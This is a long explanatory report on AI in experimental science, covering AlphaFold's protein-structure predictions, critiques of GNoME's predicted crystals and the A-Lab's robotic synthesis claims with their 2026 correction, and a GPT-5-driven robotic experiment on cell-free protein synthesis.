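A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, usually several hundred, which come in 20 standard kinds. The forces between them fold the chain into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does and where another molecule, such as a drug, can attach. Biologists can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. The shape is much harder to find, because proteins are too small to see under an optical microscope.

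Most measured structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers put a protein's gene into cells that will make the protein, purify it and try to grow it into a crystal. They then take the crystal to a synchrotron, a large machine that makes intense X-rays, and record how the crystal scatters them. The detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both to calculate the structure. They usually estimate the missing information by molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a starting model. Proteins with no similar known structure were therefore much harder to solve.

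Cryo-electron microscopy can determine a protein's structure without a crystal. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin film of ice and take pictures of hundreds of thousands of copies lying at random angles. Software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional map, and the researchers fit the atoms into it. The method works well for large proteins and for complexes of several molecules.

Measuring a single protein structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost at up to $300,000. They also describe the Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 and was designed to process many proteins quickly. It produced finished structures for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected,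 because some proteins were lost at each step.

### A quarter of a million measured, 260 million predicted

Structural biologists put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In July 2021, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold2, the system's second version, along with a free database of predicted structures.

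| Collection | Date | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| PDB (measured) | 1971 | 7 |
| PDB | 2000 | 13,583 |
| PDB | March 2026 | 250,441 |
| AlphaFold database (predicted) | July 2021 | 365,000 |
| AlphaFold database | July 2022 | over 200 million |
| AlphaFold database | September 2026 | over 260 million |

AlphaFold's first release was larger than the PDB is today. The PDB figures come from the review *Protein Data Bank*, RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* and wwPDB (2026), the partnership that runs the archive. The earlier AlphaFold figures come from Hill and Stein, and the latest from EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

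Laboratories deposited 20,974 structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. At that rate, measuring 260 million structures would take about 12,000 years, and at $100,000 each it would cost $26 trillion. Laboratories would never have measured most of the structures AlphaFold supplied, because many of the proteins are close relatives of one another and most are of no special interest.

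An even larger collection appeared in May 2026. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes 1.1 billion predictions from ESMFold2, an open-source system built at the Biohub institute in San Francisco. Most are for little-studied proteins whose sequences come from DNA in soil, seawater and other environments. Outside scientists want to know how well the system predicts the structures of proteins unlike any already measured.

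### How accurate the predictions are

Since 1994 researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure provide its amino-acid sequence, competitors submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 nanometres of their measured positions. A prediction with percentages of 70, 90, 100 and 100 scores 90, which assessors had long treated as equal to an experimental result.

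The winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. It gets much of its information from how proteins have evolved. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only when the other changes too, so positions that change together across many species are probably close to each other. This lets AlphaFold2 predict a protein's structure well even when nobody has measured the structure of a similar protein.

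*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predicting the fold of a single compact protein unit was "nearly solved" by the 2024 contest, in which competitors missed none of the folds. Protein complexes were harder to predict, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rates more than 30 per cent of them as highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to their targets. Each group got only about a quarter of these right. CASP (2026) reports that predictions of how drug-like molecules sit in proteins were often less accurate than experiments.

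Newer systems have improved on both. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced one that is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, on the protein–drug pairs least like its training examples. For antibodies it produces 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions. It also predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based calculations. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other binding proteins, and a high proportion worked in the laboratory.

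CASP presented its 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), of the Xinhua news agency, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction systems side by side and selects the best result. The rankings do not show how close the predictions came to the measured structures.

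### Why prediction worked for proteins

AlphaFold learned from a large public record of past experiments. Since the 1990s, researchers who want to publish a structure have had to deposit it in the PDB, which stores the position of every atom in a standard form along with measures of quality. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (Terwilliger and Bricogne, 2014) estimated that redoing the work behind the nearly 90,000 structures it then held might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. AlphaFold also drew evolutionary clues from databases of protein sequences, which are much cheaper to collect.

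General-purpose AI agents also depend on these records. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that the agents predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

The problem also has a well-defined answer, because a given sequence usually folds into much the same shape each time. Competitors in the CASP contest could not have seen the answers beforehand, which made it hard for them to overestimate their methods. Experimenters supplied 1,300 test cases over its first sixteen rounds, according to RCSB PDB. CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind picked the problem because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded.

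Only some of these conditions hold for predicting how to make a new ceramic, which is a separate problem from predicting which crystals should be stable. The database of known inorganic crystals is slightly larger than the PDB, but it records finished crystals, not the attempts to make them. A useful record would include the starting powders, temperatures and heating times for each attempt, including the failed ones, which chemists seldom publish. The answer is fairly well defined, because chemists can use X-ray diffraction to check whether the intended crystal formed. Blind tests would be easy to organise, as laboratories could withhold new results until the predictions were in. The main obstacle is therefore the missing record of attempts, which laboratories could compile.

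The effect of a drug in patients meets the conditions least well. Clinical records cover only the few candidates that passed earlier tests. A drug can help one patient and not another, and the result depends on the dose, the stage of the disease and what doctors count as benefit. Clinical trials could test predictions blind, but each takes years and usually covers only one or two new drugs. A model of drug effects would have far fewer examples to learn from, and its developers would wait much longer to find out whether it was right.

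### What happened to the experiments

Predictions did not simply replace measurements after 2021, since laboratories measured no fewer structures than before. Deposits to the Protein Data Bank passed 20,000 a year for the first time in 2025, and wwPDB's *20,000 Structures Deposited to the PDB in 2025* (2025) lists AI modelling among the reasons, alongside better electron microscopy and faster crystallography.

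Hill and Stein counted 61,638 protein structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, and found almost no change in the rate. More than 60 per cent of deposits near the end of that period used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. They also had not shifted much toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

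AlphaFold changed how researchers solve crystal structures. Before its release, they used molecular replacement to solve just under half of the structures with no similar known protein. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points, because they could use a prediction as the starting model. This makes the final calculation easier, but they still have to produce the protein, grow the crystal and take it to the synchrotron.

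Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence throughout, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 per cent. Deposits for proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent, while first structures did not increase. Researchers deposited more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which AlphaFold2 does not supply, and fewer with new folds.

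These percentages come from comparing proteins with one another, so they do not mean that the field's total output rose by 41 per cent. That partly explains why Hill and Stein found that the total stayed flat. But if work had shifted strongly towards well-predicted proteins, the average confidence score of newly measured proteins should have risen. Hill and Stein found that it fell slightly.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a different conclusion about new proteins. The share of work on proteins unlike those already in the archive had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued in a straight line. The decline might have slowed anyway, but the change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and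 in proteins it predicts well, which is hard to explain if AlphaFold played no part. It is still unclear whether AlphaFold has led laboratories to measure more new proteins, but none of the three studies found that laboratories now do fewer experiments.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who build on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists who had similar earlier records. The AlphaFold2 group submitted structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher, and patents were 23 to 34 per cent more likely to cite their work. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold2, but the researchers and laboratories themselves saw no significant increase in clinical citations. Better-funded or more ambitious laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold2 first, so it may not have caused all of these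 differences. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the method.

A citation in a clinical article is also a long way from a new drug in a trial. Hill and Stein looked for an earlier sign of drug development in published tests of whether small molecules act on a protein. They compared proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that did. Basic research on the unmeasured group rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the measured group, but these small-molecule tests showed no clear rise by 2024. The result for the tests is imprecise, and companies often don't publish them.

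In one of Hill and Stein's examples, a prediction led to more laboratory work. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to a group of three sperm proteins, including one with no known role in reproduction. Her team then ran experiments to confirm the prediction.

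### From a structure to a drug

AlphaFold usually predicts one shape, but many proteins change shape as they work. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found that predictions of a protein's alternative folds are often wrong, low in confidence or missing. AIhub (2026) describes one response, a version of AlphaFold guided by experimental data to capture a protein's motion, but it needs new measurements for each protein.

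Even small errors in a predicted structure can mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket, though they may not matter to a biologist who wants to know a protein's general shape. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and measured structures in which roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

AlphaFold2 also has difficulty predicting the effects of mutations. It relies heavily on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, and changing one amino acid out of several hundred barely alters that comparison. The predicted shape may therefore stay almost the same even if the mutation causes disease.

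Even with a perfect structure, most of the work of finding a drug remains. Biologists first have to show that the protein matters in a disease. They found, for example, that HIV could not infect cells without a working enzyme called protease. Other groups published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists used it to design molecules to block the enzyme. The first such drug, saquinavir, won approval in 1995. Six years was unusually quick, because regulators had sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Hill and Stein put the usual time at 10 to 15 years.

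Suppose measuring a protein's structure takes two years of a twelve-year drug project. By Amdahl's law, getting the structure instantly would make the project at most 1.2 times as fast. Many projects would save no time, because the structure was already known. Before AlphaFold2, proteins with a measured structure had over 60 times as many published drug tests, on average, as those without. Hill and Stein suggest that drug researchers may be waiting to work on the others until biologists find out what those proteins do.

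## Predicted crystals and the A-Lab: from computed candidates to powders

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that cells already make. Materials scientists usually want crystals that nobody has made, so even after a perfect prediction they still have to make one. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, an AI system that had predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. On the same day, researchers in Berkeley, California, published results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory built to make predicted crystals with very little human help.

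### Calculating whether a crystal is stable

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot release energy by rearranging into other compounds. Researchers estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of the electrons in a solid. They then compare that energy with the energy of every mixture of known compounds that contains the same atoms in the same proportions.

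Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound AB, with an energy 1,000 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the separate elements. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −500 meV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −550 meV per atom, it is 50 meV per atom lower than that mixture and should not break down. At −450 meV per atom, it would release energy by splitting into A and AB. The convex hull is the line showing the lowest energy that any compound or mixture can reach at each composition, and a crystal counts as stable if it lies on the hull.

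This result depends on which competing compounds researchers know about. If someone later finds A₂B at −750 meV per atom, A₃B could split into A₂B and pure A, with an average energy of about −563 meV per atom. That is lower than A₃B's −550, so A₃B would no longer count as stable, even though its own energy has not changed.

### What the calculation leaves out

A standard DFT calculation applies at absolute zero, with every atom in its own fixed position. Chemists make most inorganic crystals in furnaces, often at around 1,000 °C, and heat favours disorder. If two metals are chemically similar, their atoms can share one set of positions at random instead of each having its own. For each position that two metals share equally, complete disorder lowers the crystal's free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature, by

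kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to 76 meV per shared position. One of the A-Lab's targets was MgTi₂NiO₆, in which magnesium and nickel can share two of every ten atomic positions. Disorder therefore lowers its free energy by about 15 meV per atom (76 × 2/10). The ordered version will form at that temperature only if its energy is lower by more than that to begin with.

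Fifteen meV is a small amount of energy, but it is more than the A-Lab's limit for targets, which was 10 meV per atom above the hull, and more than the average difference between GNoME's energy predictions and DFT, which is 11 meV. Researchers leave disorder out because DFT cannot put half an atom of each metal in one position. To include it, they would have to calculate many arrangements for each crystal, which takes too much computing time for hundreds of thousands of candidates.

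A chemist also can't learn from the calculation which powders to mix or how long to heat them. The mixture can form a different compound before it reaches the predicted one, and then stop changing. Stability isn't strictly necessary either, since diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure and still lasts indefinitely.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

GNoME learned from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals that Berkeley Lab had built up over a decade (Berkeley Lab, 2023). In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe training neural networks on about 69,000 of its entries to predict a crystal's energy. They generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the networks to select the promising ones. They checked these with DFT and retrained the networks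 on the results, a form of active learning that uses a calculation in place of a laboratory experiment. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the compounds already in the databases. When Merchant and colleagues also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same measure. Google DeepMind (2023) gave about 380,000 of the new predictions to the Materials Project.

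Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, about one in 500. This shows that the method can find real crystals, but it is not a success rate, because these laboratories were not testing GNoME's predictions and nobody had tried to make most of the others. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated some predictions with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84 per cent of the two- and three-element crystals remained stable. This check left out temperature and disorder, which the researchers list among the open problems, along with whether anyone can make the crystals.

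Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then examined the list. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they report "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found that every one had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. Usually the only difference was that the prediction gave similar metals separate positions, while in a real crystal the metals would almost certainly be mixed across those positions.

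The full list of 384,870 entries shows the same problem as the sample of ten. Assigning separate positions to similar metals makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types on the list all lack a centre of symmetry and together cover about 34 per cent of the entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the database of known inorganic crystals lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri conclude that the calculations assigned separate positions to atoms that heat would mix.

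They also counted 41,667 entries, or 11 per cent, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium, so actinium compounds are impractical for products.

Cheetham and Seshadri reserve the word "material" for a compound that has been shown to do something useful, and GNoME's predicted compounds had not been. Merchant and colleagues had identified 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri found the examples encouraging but noted that they contain ions like those of tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to react at the voltages a battery needs.

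Google DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. The two sides disagree more about what to call the results than about the calculations. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the predicted compositions were generally credible and the approach was sound. But if similar metals mix in most of these crystals, many of the 381,000 entries are variations on compounds that chemists already know, and the number of new materials is much smaller.

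### How the A-Lab makes a powder

Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, runs the A-Lab. Its first results appeared in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023). The paper came out together with the GNoME paper, but the A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project. The researchers used Google DeepMind's data only as a second check on stability.

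The researchers looked for compounds that the Materials Project listed as theoretical, and left out rare, toxic and radioactive elements and anything difficult to handle. This left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of them would be stable in air, and the researchers chose 58 whose ingredients they could easily get.

A model trained on 33,343 synthesis procedures, which software had extracted from 24,304 papers, proposed up to five recipes for each target. For a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, MgNi(PO₃)₄, the first recipe used magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate, the most common source of each element. For the second, the software found the most similar compound that chemists had made from other ingredients, a phosphate of barium and magnesium, and copied its recipe with nickel oxide in place of barium carbonate. Another model, trained on published heating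 data, set the temperature at 900 °C.

A robot then weighed the powders and mixed them for nine minutes with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls. After the mixture dried, a robotic arm loaded it into one of four furnaces, each of which held up to eight samples. The furnace heated slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the final temperature, and stayed there for four hours. For a recipe at 1,000 °C, the heating and the four-hour hold take about seven hours in total. Other robots ground the cooled sample and put it into an X-ray diffraction instrument for eight minutes.

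The instrument records how strongly the powder scatters X-rays at each angle. Every crystal produces peaks at its own angles, which depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and a mixture produces the peaks of all its ingredients. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so software simulated one from each calculated structure. A neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals containing the same elements, and identified the crystals most likely to be in the sample. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the sizes and proportions of these crystals until their combined pattern matches the measurement as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the software recorded a success and stopped.

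If none of the literature recipes worked, an active-learning program chose further experiments. It relied on the ideas that solids usually react two at a time and that a reaction tends to stall if it first forms compounds that would release little energy by reacting further.

A calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, shows how this worked. The mixtures from the first four recipes melted at 1,100 °C and became glassy on cooling. At 800 °C they all formed the same two simpler phosphates, which would release only 8 meV per atom by turning into the target. The program therefore tried combinations of ingredients that had not yet been observed to form both phosphates. One of them produced a different intermediate at 900 °C, which could release 77 meV per atom by reacting with calcium oxide. At 1,000 °C the target made up 75 per cent of the sample.

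The program also stored every reaction between two ingredients, 88 in all, and skipped experiments whose outcome it could work out from these. For one target it had 72 possible combinations of ingredients and temperature. It ruled out 24 because calcium hydroxide was already known to turn into calcium oxide when heated. The rest soon proved to follow one of two reaction routes, both of which stalled. In some cases this method removed up to 80 per cent of the possible experiments.

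### The results reported in 2023

Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37 per cent of them produced their target. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds and active learning produced the other six, so most of the successes depended on what chemists had already published.

Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures. Each of these targets needed at least one reaction step with a driving force below 50 meV per atom, which is too little to move atoms quickly through solid grains. Chemists usually respond by grinding the sample and heating it again, or by using a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's program could do neither. The researchers tried both by hand and obtained two more compounds, raising the total to 43. The other nine still failed, including two that had been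 reheated for a whole day. Automation does not make atoms move faster through a solid, and longer heating would have lengthened every cycle.

Of the other six failures, one occurred because an ingredient evaporated and another because the sample formed a glass. A third target was less stable than competing compounds according to the original calculation, so the researchers had expected it to fail. For the last three, the calculation was probably wrong. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound. The target had looked stable only because DFT wrongly rates LaMnO₃ as very unstable.

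Among the 58 targets, calculated stability did not clearly predict which ones the A-Lab could make. The researchers had already excluded everything far from the hull, so the calculation may still be useful as a filter. But among the candidates that pass, the exact score is little help in deciding what to make first.

### Known compounds reported as new

Within four months, chemists at Princeton University and University College London had re-examined all 43 reported compounds and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

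Leeman and colleagues concentrated on the 36 compounds that each made up more than half of their sample, including the two that needed human help. In 24 of the 36 cases, the A-Lab had probably made a known disordered compound instead of the ordered target. They also judged that 18 of the 36 fits to the X-ray data were very poor, and that three compounds were correctly identified but already known. Some samples had more than one of these problems.

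Mg₃NiO₄ shows how disorder can mislead the analysis. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel each have their own positions. That arrangement would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion to form a disordered crystal, which chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit of this crystal shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms across in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so the share of nickel was about

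(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26.

A quarter of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are nickel, so the sample had the intended composition. But all the evidence fits an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, with no sign of the predicted ordered crystal.

X-rays sometimes cannot show whether the atoms in a compound are ordered or mixed. Five of the reported compounds contained lead, antimony and one other metal. In one, that metal was tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51. Atoms scatter X-rays according to their number of electrons, so the pattern looks almost the same whether the tin and antimony are ordered or mixed. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five compounds in 1985 and 1986. The compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment with variants that date back to ancient Egypt.

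Ignoring disorder therefore caused two errors. DFT treated the ordered version of a known substance as a separate compound, so it looked like a new target. The software then searched the X-ray pattern for that target, and a disordered crystal of the same composition often matched well enough. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones.

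Their own analysis used X-ray data reconstructed from published graphs, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive. But the argument about the missing order does not depend on fine details of the data, because Szymanski and colleagues had given no evidence that the metals were ordered.

### The correction of 2026

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* in January, more than two years after the original paper. They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain the patterns equally well. They removed the forty-first compound from the paper because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science.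 They also changed the paper's title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| | As published in 2023 | As corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71 per cent) | 36 (63 per cent) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that worked | 37 per cent | 30 per cent |

The correction accepts the main objection without saying that the A-Lab failed to make its compounds. The methods section of the 2023 paper already counted a disordered version of a target as a success, and the corrected paper says so in its main text. The 36 confirmed compounds therefore do not contradict the 24 cases of likely disorder that Leeman and colleagues found. The two sides still differ over how good some of the fits are. (The number 36 is a coincidence: the chemists' 36 included the two compounds made by hand and left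 out those that formed less than half of a sample.)

The A-Lab failed more often with unfamiliar compounds. In the corrected paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab failed to make eight of those 44 and nine of the 13 targets with no earlier report.

The software had not seen the earlier reports, so it did not copy their recipes. A more likely explanation is that any compound made before can be made again, whereas some of the others may be unstable or need unusual methods. At most four of the thirteen targets without earlier reports succeeded, or 31 per cent. Thirteen is too few for a reliable success rate, but this result is a better guide to how the A-Lab would do with unknown crystals than the overall 63 per cent.

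### Identification takes longer than synthesis

Each X-ray measurement took eight minutes, so the A-Lab's 21 daily samples kept the instrument busy for less than three hours a day. The bottleneck was therefore interpreting the measurements rather than taking them. The samples took 17 days to make, but agreeing on a count of what they contained took more than two years. Much of that time probably went on correspondence and peer review, so it doesn't measure the work involved. But the original count was wrong, and only human experts discovered the error.

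Leeman and colleagues conclude that automated Rietveld refinement is not yet reliable. Better software could solve part of the problem, for example by checking whether a known disordered compound fits the diffraction pattern before accepting a new ordered one. But software cannot distinguish two crystals that give the same pattern. Chemists then need other measurements, such as the sample's exact composition or images from an electron microscope. Composition is also hard to measure in an impure sample, and the A-Lab stopped work on a target once it made up 50 per cent of the sample.

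Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. Suppose a chemist spends nine days making and measuring a sample and one day establishing what it is. If robots do the first part a hundred times faster and the chemist still does the second, the whole job becomes only about nine times as fast:

1/(0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2.

Mistakes in identification can also misdirect later experiments, because the active-learning program chooses each experiment based on the compounds identified in the last one. Szymanski and colleagues say the software identifies the main compound in a sample reliably enough to guide the next step, even when it gets the rest wrong. That may be enough to improve a recipe, but claiming to have discovered a new material requires stronger evidence.

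### A backlog of 490 years

GNoME produced candidates far faster than the A-Lab could make them. At 36 compounds in 17 days, making 380,000 crystals would take

380,000 × 17/36 = 179,000 days,

or about 490 years. This seems to be a perfect example of Coley's "execution gap" between what software can propose and what laboratories can carry out.

The estimate is optimistic in some ways, partly because the 17 days were unusually productive. Over a year and a half the A-Lab processed 2,455 samples, or between four and five a day, about a fifth of the rate during the published run. At that pace the backlog would take more than 2,000 years to clear. The A-Lab had also picked targets that were easy to handle, most of them related to known materials. But the work is easy to divide among laboratories, because making one crystal seldom depends on the result for another. At the rate of the published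 run, a hundred A-Labs could finish in five years if they had enough money and ingredients.

But making all the crystals would be a poor use of a hundred laboratories. About a tenth of the crystals contain highly radioactive elements, and many others would be disordered versions of known compounds. A successful synthesis shows only that the compound exists, and somebody would still have to find out whether it conducts electricity, stores lithium or does anything else useful.

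Starting from a use makes more sense. At its 2023 pace, the A-Lab would need about eight months to make Merchant and colleagues' 528 possible lithium conductors. It would need a week to make the 15 new oxides of lithium and manganese they found that might replace the cobalt oxide in battery cathodes. Choosing which crystals to make eliminates most of the 490 years, and chemists can improve the choice by removing likely duplicates first. Smit and Garcia (2026) similarly argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI needs to be combined with chemical knowledge, because data are scarce and synthesis is complex.

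There is a reasonable case for making some crystals with no use in mind. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, often long after their discovery. Lithium cobalt oxide and gallium nitride were both such compounds, or close to it. Trying to make a wide range of crystals would also produce the large record of recipes, including failures, that a synthesis equivalent of AlphaFold would need and that is now missing. A few thousand varied targets might be enough to start this record, even if half of them failed.

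### The A-Lab in 2026

The A-Lab now works through the night. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, published in July 2026, a custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. In battery work, the lab has also begun to test how its compounds perform, by measuring how well ions move through its samples. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, work stops and a graduate student gets a message, sometimes while in bed.

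Scientific American puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. The article does not explain the comparison, and the figure depends heavily on what the human is doing. At the A-Lab's 2023 rate of 21 samples a day, it would imply a chemist who finished one sample about every five days, which is slow for someone who can put several crucibles in a furnace at once. Ceder sees another advantage in short cycles. He says people lose interest when they have to wait three months for an answer, and ask different questions when they get answers quickly.

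The laboratory is also installing a furnace that will monitor each reaction as it happens. Researchers now know only what went in and what came out, so they have to infer the steps between. A record of those steps would let them see where a reaction stalled, without running a separate experiment at each temperature. Ceder's group hopes to use such data to predict how to make a compound before trying it.

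Scientific American mentions no product that uses a material from the A-Lab. The 2023 paper tested only whether the compounds had formed. The candidates on GNoME's list also had no demonstrated use when Cheetham and Seshadri examined it. But three years would be very fast for a new material to reach the market. The lithium-ion battery took 15 years to get from Whittingham's first cell to Sony's product, even though Whittingham already knew what he wanted his material to do.

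## Cell-free protein production: a language model directing a robotic laboratory

The A-Lab chose its experiments with a program written for one kind of chemistry. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds laboratory robots, reported an experiment in which GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, designed tens of thousands of recipes for making a protein, and robots tested them. The best recipe cost 40 per cent less per gram of protein than a published benchmark. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI presents the work as a way past a general limit, arguing that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration".

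### Making protein without living cells

Biologists can make proteins using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones, a method called cell-free protein synthesis. They grow *E. coli* bacteria, burst them under high pressure and spin out the debris. The remaining liquid, called the lysate, still contains the machinery that reads genes and builds proteins. If they add DNA for the protein they want, along with raw materials and an energy source, the mixture makes that protein within about a day. To make a different protein, they only have to change the DNA.

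The raw materials include amino acids for the protein, nucleotides for the RNA copy of the gene, a fuel such as sugar, several salts, and a buffer that keeps the mixture from turning acidic. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified and highly efficient cell-free protein synthesis system for prokaryotes*, cut a system's core components from 35 to seven. A set of 21 optional ingredients allows 2²¹, or about two million, combinations, without counting different amounts of each.

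Each ingredient's effect also depends on the others. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) added a buffer, magnesium, ribose and phosphate one at a time to a minimal recipe. None raised the yield, yet their best recipe contains all four. A researcher relying on those single-ingredient tests would have rejected them, much as BASF would have rejected most promoters if it had tested them one at a time on pure iron.

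Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 recipes in about 175 hours of laboratory work. They chose some with statistical designs, some with active-learning software and some by their own judgement. The chemicals in many older recipes cost more than $4,000 per litre, about three quarters of the cost of materials. The resulting recipe used $143 of chemicals per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre. It was the benchmark GPT-5 had to beat. The lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of its cost, so cheaper chemicals could save little more.

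### Six rounds in six months

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts for whole plates of 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times, and the other wells held controls and reference samples. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, usually kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the yield from the brightness of the test protein, which glows green. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next round.

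People prepared the lysate, the DNA and the stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the robots' instructions. GPT-5 wrote in early notes that repeated tests of the same recipe varied by more than 40 per cent. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 ingredients that the laboratory did not stock, and the staff bought the ones they could find.

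| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
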